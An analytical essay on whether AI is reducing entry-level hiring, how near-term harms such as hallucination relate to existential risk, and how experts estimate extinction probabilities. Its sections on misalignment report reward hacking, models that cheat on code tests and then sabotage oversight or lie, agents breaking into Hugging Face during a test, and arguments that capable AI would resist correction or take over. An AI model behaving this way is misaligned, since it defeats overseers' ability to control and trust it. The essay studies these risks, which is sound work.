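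Remote work could hurt beginners because it is harder to train someone who is rarely in the same room. Lambert and Schindler, two economists who studied online professional profiles and job ads, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the ADP data and found the opposite. By 2025, the share of young people among new hires was 1.5 percentage points lower, relative to 2019, in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and remote work had no negative effect once they accounted for AI. The two teams used the same equation but different data, and Lambert and Schindler defined junior workers by the seniority of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. Until someone explains why the results conflict, remote work remains a serious alternative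 explanation for the decline in junior hiring.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has a simpler explanation, Lichtenberg reports. Employers are neither hiring nor firing much, which hurts people looking for their first job most. This could produce a gap between occupations even if every employer cut hiring equally. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. Many people in less exposed jobs started at 18, so they are already employed by 22. A general hiring freeze would therefore reduce the number of 22–25-year-olds faster in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds, where the difference in starting age matters less.

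### Why education is harder to rule out

Accounting for degrees halves the gap, far more than any other single factor in the table does. In a slightly different sample, limited to firms with records since 2021, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Perhaps the market for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. More workers in exposed occupations now have degrees, and the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling, so employers may find them less prepared.

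But controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. A degree mostly certifies codified knowledge, and if AI replaces that kind of knowledge, it should reduce employment most in occupations with many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. Better statistics won't narrow it much, because the most and least exposed occupations overlap so little in education. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% of workers with degrees. Blockchain News, summarizing a labor-market study by Anthropic, reports that the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47% more than unexposed workers and are nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

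Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed. Receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are among the exposed workers who don't usually need a degree. A weak market for graduates can't easily explain losses in such jobs, so education probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

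Hosseini and Lichtinger tested more directly whether junior jobs disappear at firms that adopt AI, using the résumés of about 66 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. Within the next six quarters, it fell about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

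Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm gave about the same figure, so general trouble at firms that adopted AI can't explain the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that junior jobs at these firms react more strongly to surprise changes in interest rates. The main weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that decides to employ fewer juniors might advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan, in which case it would be using AI to carry out the cuts, but AI would not have caused them.

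Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no evidence that chatbots had reduced young workers' employment in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. As in the United States, early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced their employment of young workers any more than workplaces that didn't.

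The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the effect on total hours was at most 2%, and any fall in early-career workers' share of the staff was at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most about 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33). The share fell by about 0.6 points, so adoption could explain less than a quarter of the decline.

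Some chatbot users said the tools had created new tasks for them, such as checking AI output, and 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

The American and Danish results may differ because the researchers defined adoption differently. Encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish comparison group also included AI users, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to support their use. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they show little about the far more capable agents that companies use now.

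Hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, discussed above, could also reconcile the studies. If firms that don't yet use AI have also stopped hiring beginners, junior employment will fall at adopters and non-adopters alike, and comparing them will show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, along with changes in the wider economy. I would be careful with this explanation because it is hard to refute. Either a fall at adopters alone or an equal fall everywhere would count as evidence that AI reduces junior hiring. To support it, researchers would have to show that the non-adopters that cut hiring were the ones that expected most from AI.

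### Why unemployment has stayed low

Studies of the whole labor market have found even less evidence that AI is affecting jobs. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI came into wide use. Exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. Brookings explained in presenting the results that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. The lab again found no clear signal in an October 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

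These results are compatible with the Stanford study, which also found no widespread losses. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall among those workers reduces total employment by about 0.6% at most over three and a half years, which would barely show in a measure that covers all workers.

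More surprisingly, recent graduates' unemployment hasn't jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the national household survey for June, July and August 2026, when the year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. It was no worse than usual in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

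Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase over time. They found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that suit remote work. The household survey includes few people of this age in each occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect of AI, though probably not the sort of collapse that some executives have predicted.

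The Dallas Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, used the same survey and found a likely reason why the gap can exist alongside low unemployment. Its paper *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs were not the main cause, nor was greater difficulty finding work among people already unemployed. Those who stay at university instead of looking for work don't raise the unemployment rate.

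US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month nationwide. The count depends on what companies announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not mention it. More importantly for beginners, the count leaves out people who were never hired.

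Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job ads was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

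The 700,000 is a measured decline, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that an old trend would have continued through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. The researchers warn that interest rates and pandemic over-hiring may account for part of the shortfall. AI is also responsible for some of the job growth elsewhere that helps keep unemployment down. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centers are 319,000 above trend. Those jobs count in the national total, but few of them will go to recent accounting graduates.

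### What would show that AI is the cause

The most useful evidence would come from firms that get AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Suppose a large accounting company gives the same AI tools to its offices in random order, and the offices that get them first also cut trainee hiring first, mainly for the work that AI has taken over. Interest rates, remote work and the supply of graduates would not explain that pattern, because they would affect the early and late offices alike.

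None of the studies above includes such a comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't separate firms that adopted AI from those that didn't, because ADP removes its clients' names before sharing the data. As a rough substitute, they compared states by how much people use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. One would expect this if AI were responsible, but states that use a lot of AI also tend to have more technology companies and remote work.

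The accounting experiment could still underestimate AI's effect, because offices due to get the tools later would know this and might stop hiring trainees before the tools arrived.

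## What separates a near-term harm from a long-term risk

People usually call hallucination and lost entry-level jobs "near-term" problems and extinction a "long-term" one, as though the main difference were the date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers use the two terms and found four distinctions mixed together:

- Capabilities: how advanced AI has to be to cause the harm.
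- Impacts: whether society feels the effects soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: how well people understand the harm, and how much they are speculating.
- Extremity: how large the harm is.

Harms differ in how soon the technology behind them arrives and how long their effects last. Both are matters of degree, and a harm can be near-term in one respect and long-term in the other. AI that already exists may have effects that last for generations, for example if biased algorithms make inequality harder to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases because they fit neither label.

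The labels also lead people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey showing that experts didn't expect such AI soon. Two researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem.

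The table applies these distinctions to four outcomes. It puts the size of the damage together with how long it lasts.

| Outcome | When it arises | AI it would take | How severe and lasting | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Now | Models already in use | Mostly small and correctable once someone notices; occasionally serious, as in a medical note | Well documented, though nobody knows the total damage |
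| Loss of entry-level jobs | Now | Models already in use | Lower earnings, possibly for ten years; perhaps a later shortage of experienced staff | Young workers have fallen behind in exposed occupations, but economists dispute how much AI is to blame |
| Mass unemployment | By 2030, on Amodei's 2025 forecast | Agents that do most office work with little help | Severe for millions of people, until new jobs or policies make up for it, if they do | Speculative; US unemployment is still low |
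| Human extinction | Within a decade, later or never, depending on the forecaster | In most accounts, AI that far surpasses people at planning, or AI that helps someone build a weapon | Total and permanent | Forecasters disagree enormously, and some call their own figures guesses |

The "when" column separates these outcomes least well. Coxon's warning about extinction and Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment both run to about 2030. If the findings on Canadian recessions apply, the near-term harm could also last through the decade Hubinger gives for the long-term risk, because a graduate who can't find a suitable first job this year might still be earning less in 2036.

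A forecast can place even a slow route to extinction in the near future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction. Calling such a risk long-term describes its severity, not its timing. Forecasts like this may well be wrong, but how certain a harm is and how soon it would occur are separate questions.

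In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implied that advanced AI was very far off, which looks much less plausible now. But Ng was also asking how anyone could work productively on a problem so far outside their experience, and that is still a fair question about the more speculative scenarios.

Apart from timing, near-term harms and long-term risks differ in severity and certainty, and the worst outcomes are the ones people understand least. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between severity and certainty is a central reason for the divide between the two groups of researchers. Moral views also matter, since someone who thinks we should help the worst-off people first may choose to work on today's injustices regardless of the forecasts.

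The choice would be less stark if near-term harms could lead to catastrophe. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Several researchers think near-term harms and catastrophic risks are more closely connected than that.

### Hallucination as a small case of misalignment

Developers can't measure exactly what they want from a model, so they train it on a stand-in, such as people's ratings or a test score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank answers in the order developers would. Benchmarks that score "I don't know" no better than a false answer have this fault.

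Worries about misaligned AI start from the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong behavior from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

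Better grading might not be enough to prevent hallucination. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of an agent that aims at fluent text and learns from an imperfect grader. Even if the grader favors true answers on average, the agent can settle into either truthfulness or hallucination, depending on where it starts and on chance variation in its training data. The result shows only that a simplified agent can get stuck hallucinating, so it doesn't establish how often real models do.

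The path from hallucination to catastrophe would have roughly four steps: a faulty reward teaches a model unwanted behavior, the behavior grows into a goal, the model resists attempts to change that goal, and it is capable enough to succeed. Hallucination is good evidence for the first step. The weakest step is from behavior to goal. A model that invents a birthday isn't trying to achieve anything by it, and nothing suggests that it would resist being trained to stop. On one test, Google removed most of its models' wrong answers in under a year, which would be surprising if the models were resisting the change. Gao and colleagues also found that hallucination belongs to a broader tendency to please the user, which doesn't fit the usual fear of AI that defies people.

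Models that learn to cheat are more worrying. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned during training to cheat on the tests that checked its code. This model became more likely to sabotage human oversight, while a comparison model that almost never cheated became less likely to do so. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports a similar finding from Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat for rewards on programming tasks could begin to deceive and sabotage, and strict instructions against cheating made this more likely.

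These experiments show that a badly chosen reward can have effects far beyond the task it was for. But getting around a test is much closer to evading control than guessing a date is, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face to complete a test are a better warning about misalignment than fake citations are.

### Unreliable AI as a risk factor

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that starts somewhere else. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the countries fighting it might develop or use weapons that could kill everyone.

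Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several routes from near-term harms to long-term risks. Recommendation algorithms on social media can spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, so that in a pandemic fewer people trust the authorities enough to get vaccinated or stay in quarantine. An AI arms race could increase the chance of a nuclear first strike and tempt developers to skimp on safety. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. They also cite an example of unreliable output in critical work, although the cause was tampering. When researchers added faulty data, at a rate of 8%, to the training data of a system that recommends drug doses, the doses for half the patients changed by more than 75%.

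Hallucination could do similar damage by accident. Suppose a health ministry uses a model to summarize laboratory reports early in an outbreak. According to the reports, patients stay infectious for ten days, but the model writes five in its summary. Nobody notices, the ministry sets a five-day quarantine, and people go home while they can still infect others.

This could cost many lives. The argument is weakest in the step from there to a catastrophe that humanity couldn't recover from, because other countries' laboratories would publish their own figures, and rising case numbers would soon show that the quarantine was too short. The danger would be greater if many governments relied on the same model, because they might all make the same mistake, or if there was no time to check, as with a warning of a missile attack.

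Job loss could also be a risk factor. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from moving toward populism. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that divided legislatures find it harder to pass laws against major dangers. But angry voters might also demand strict limits on AI, which could make a catastrophe less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, such as help in responding to disasters, so their argument doesn't establish that current AI increases existential risk overall.

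### Gradual disempowerment

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, humanity loses control without any machine rebelling. They start from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters even more. Their argument then runs as follows:

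1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost all work, and companies that keep employing people lose out to those that don't.
2. Less of the country's income goes to wages. People have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and use AI in their offices, police forces and armies. They have less reason to educate and satisfy their citizens, and less to fear from protests.
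4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of more AI, which makes them richer still.
5. People lose any real influence. They may remain comfortable, or AI systems may outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

The loss of entry-level jobs could be an early stage of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies and individuals will stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which makes people easier to replace once AI has them. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, which is consistent with this. If employers train fewer beginners, fewer people will later be able to check what AI produces, and organizations will have to take more of it on trust.

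Income data don't yet show whether the process has begun. Kulveit and colleagues say that US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures in which labor's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The decline in those figures came before ChatGPT existed, and Americans could still vote and had plenty to spend. The same paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as labor's share fell.

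Even a decade of higher wages wouldn't refute the scenario, however. In Kulveit and colleagues' sketch of the transition, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

The weakest step in the disempowerment argument is from losing work to losing political power. Retired people don't work, yet politicians compete for their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, counters the argument by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The comparison with retired people is limited, though, because their governments still depend on everyone else's work.

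Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and so can ignore them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but overstates it by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. People in those two countries live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, which suggests that the protections in place before the money arrives matter a great deal. Similarly, *Position* argues that governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to care about workers.

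Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios like this include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, and that they assume the public will mostly stay passive. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also expects that fear of powerful AI could redirect its development before such AI exists, and the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 may be an early sign of this.

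Kulveit and colleagues think that AI policing could stop unrest before it becomes a threat. That may eventually be true, but strikes and elections would still work for years before then. Jedlička doesn't conclude that we are safe, because a revolt can fail, turn violent or strengthen the people already in charge.

### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. A hospital, for example, might cope with any one of a power cut, a computer failure or the absence of a third of its staff, but have to close if all three happened in the same week.

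Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments spy on everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack using AI then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggle to restore order because the public no longer trusts what it is told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

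Job loss plays a substantial part in this scenario, though on a scale far beyond anything in today's employment data. Hallucination would play a smaller part by adding to the general doubt about what is true. Neither harm has to be catastrophic on its own, because the danger comes from society having little spare capacity left when the power goes out.

The weakest step is the last one, where collapse becomes permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the world is now so interconnected that a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be irreversible, since most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years. The scenario needs a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.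 Its larger wars could prevent rebuilding if they involved nuclear or biological weapons, but then the weapons would be the cause of the permanent damage.

Jedlička's objection applies here too, since people would presumably respond to the earlier disruptions. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to simulate how the harms interact and find the thresholds at which they become dangerous. Until they do, nobody can say how much closer hallucination or unemployment brings a society to collapse, or whether reducing one would make up for an increase in the other.

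### Catastrophes that need none of these steps

Even if all four links are real, fixing hallucination and saving entry-level jobs might do nothing to prevent the worst scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses misuse and loss of control as routes to extinction, and neither begins with hallucination or job loss.

Researchers have shown that a system for designing medicines could easily be repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Similar methods might produce new pathogens. More accurate models could make this danger worse, because invented steps in a laboratory procedure waste an attacker's time.

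Humans could lose control of an AI with almost any goal. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help the AI achieve its goal, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it. This could happen even if the country had full employment and the system answered every factual question accurately. Jedlička likewise accepts that an AI takeover could happen regardless of what the public thinks or does.

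Some critics of existential risk argue that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, gullible or malicious, and that society should tackle those failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent a lot of harm, but argue that it may not be enough. Researchers might have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. People may also be unable to correct them well enough, and with superintelligence they might get only one chance.

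Another common argument is that people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI, because it would need them to run power plants and make computer chips until the whole economy was automated. If so, every job people keep in those industries is a small safeguard. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this would hold back a superintelligence, which could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. The safeguard might work better against a less capable system. Entry-level office jobs would add little protection in either case, because few people in them could stop an AI by refusing to work.

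### Measures that serve both concerns

The measures most likely to serve both concerns make it easier to see what AI systems are doing. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators could then examine how often a model makes things up and whether it tries to evade control, provided their instructions cover both. Tools that read a model's internal activity could show when it is guessing, and might eventually help detect deception. Kasirzadeh notes that research on how models make decisions began with social harms and has since become a method for studying existential risk.

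Rewards that are harder to cheat would also help with both. Open rubrics alone wouldn't be enough, because they reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know a fact, which is a much narrower skill than honesty about its own actions.

Requiring a person to approve critical decisions could catch hallucinations and keep people in charge, but only if that person had the time and knowledge to disagree. The Pakistani trial of doctors suggests that training alone doesn't guarantee this. Subsidies for training beginners, like Singapore's, would help young workers now and preserve the expertise that oversight needs later. Of the measures aimed at jobs, these subsidies seem most likely to reduce catastrophic risk too, although that benefit would take years.

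Taxing AI to support displaced workers is harder to judge, because the payments would relieve poverty but give the state more power over the people who receive them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces labor and people can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that managing the risk would largely mean making sure those needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues favor progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they warn that people who live on government payments depend on the government's goodwill. They also expect companies to look for ways around costly restrictions, and countries that adopt them to fall behind those that don't, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

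Other measures serve mainly one concern. Software that checks whether a cited court case exists would save judges a lot of time but do nothing about engineered pathogens. Better unemployment insurance would help people whose jobs disappear, but wouldn't stop an AI from escaping a test environment. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased and toxic material from training data could reduce present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a biological weapon, but wouldn't affect hallucination or junior hiring. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh suggests international monitoring of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative ones, a network of bodies that each watch a sector.

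Slowing down the development of the most capable models could reduce catastrophic risk and would give workers and schools time to adapt, but companies could go on installing the models they already have. In Asriyan and colleagues' model of careers, the most harmful automation replaces junior workers without raising output much. A pause that left AI at that level could therefore be safer for humanity but worse for new graduates.

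## How to compare the size of the harms

Whether a pause that makes humanity safer is worth the harm to new graduates depends on how much each effect matters. People who put extinction first often compare the two by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000, for example, is an expected loss of $10. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

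1. There is some probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.
2. The loss would be vast, because it would include everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later.
3. We should weigh each possible loss by its probability.
4. The catastrophe is so much larger than any near-term harm that it still dominates after this weighting, even if its probability is low.

The usual conclusion is that preventing the catastrophe should come first. This also assumes that money and effort would reduce the risk enough to justify that priority, since a bigger problem can also be harder to make progress on.

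### What probabilities experts give

In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted this version, gives the wording.

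The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, collects forecasts from both experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions). Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) charts the forecasts from FRI's 2022 tournament. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project for people who disagreed about AI, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May–June 2026 round of a regular panel.

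| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 (Shendruk) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Highest group median 4.75%; answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75% |
| 22 people who disagreed about AI (FRI) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% among the worried, 0.12% among the skeptics |
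| Expert panel, 2026 (FRI) | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The mean estimate in the 2023 survey is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38–51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

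The 2026 panel considered a less extreme outcome, the loss of a tenth of humanity, which humanity could survive. "Slow" meant that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" meant that by then it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, the panel would presumably lean further toward 10% today.

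The same experts gave a 62% chance to a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In an infrastructure failure like that, unreliable AI would do far more damage than it does with fake citations, but without threatening extinction.

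Most of the more recent figures come from individual remarks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but that result doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

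### Why the estimates differ so much

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two reasons, besides the different meanings of "doom", why experts' estimates of its probability differ. Many experts don't say what period their estimates cover, and they make different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond.

Wording can also change survey answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), asking about the automation of labor, instead of AI that can do most human professions, moved the median date by more than 69 years. Tim van Erven, a researcher who regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

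Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the attendees' median estimate was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

Shendruk's more basic objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has any data on extinctions caused by AI, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions against centuries of data. Shendruk also thinks that averaging such guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one.

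FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* partly tests the 2022 tournament's forecasts, using the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers so far. People who had predicted near-term events well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who had predicted them badly, so we can't use their record to decide whom to believe. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, giving average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks. That should make people wary of the superforecasters' reassuring figures, but predicting a gold medal in a mathematics contest is a different skill from predicting a catastrophe. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so Shendruk is too quick to dismiss averages, although FRI could show this benefit only for short-range questions.

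The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that people who manage risks often have to work with rough numbers, because doing nothing is a choice too. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers, who also had no large trials to go on, put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle program's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' figure was far closer. But the engineers knew the machine they were judging, while AI researchers are mostly estimating the risk from systems that don't exist yet.

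### How low a probability is low enough to ignore?

Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests, as a very crude standard, that the acceptable risk of human extinction should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about one in 10 million. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times that.

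Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. He thinks the editors put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone, so anyone who wants to set it aside needs a very strong case. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish that preventing extinction should come before everything else, and Price himself wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

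Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts one of the main reasons for thinking the probability is high, the argument that a capable AI would seek power whatever its goal. Thorstad separates three claims that this argument runs together:

- Power would help an AI achieve its goals.
- The AI will therefore try to get some power.
- It will go so far that humanity permanently loses control.

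Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that neither the usual informal arguments nor a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking establishes the third claim. Most examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal come from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests with them. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

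A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong, though their testers had removed safeguards. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is more persuasive. It should lower one's estimate of the risk of a takeover by power-seeking AI, but not of the risk of misuse, which doesn't require AI to seek power.

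Thorstad thinks a strong claim needs a strong argument, while Price thinks a weak argument is enough to justify guarding against a grave danger. These views are compatible, because guarding against a catastrophe takes less evidence than believing it will happen, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### A worked comparison

The following figures are illustrative. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the country has about 340 million people.

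- All American lives: 340 million × $10 million = $3,400 trillion
- Expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction: $34 trillion
- A million missing junior jobs at $50,000 each: $50 billion a year
- Cut in extinction risk worth the same amount: $50 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9985% would therefore be worth as much as all the missing jobs are worth in a year. Even if the risk is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, the expected loss is about $4 trillion, or what those jobs are worth over 80 years.

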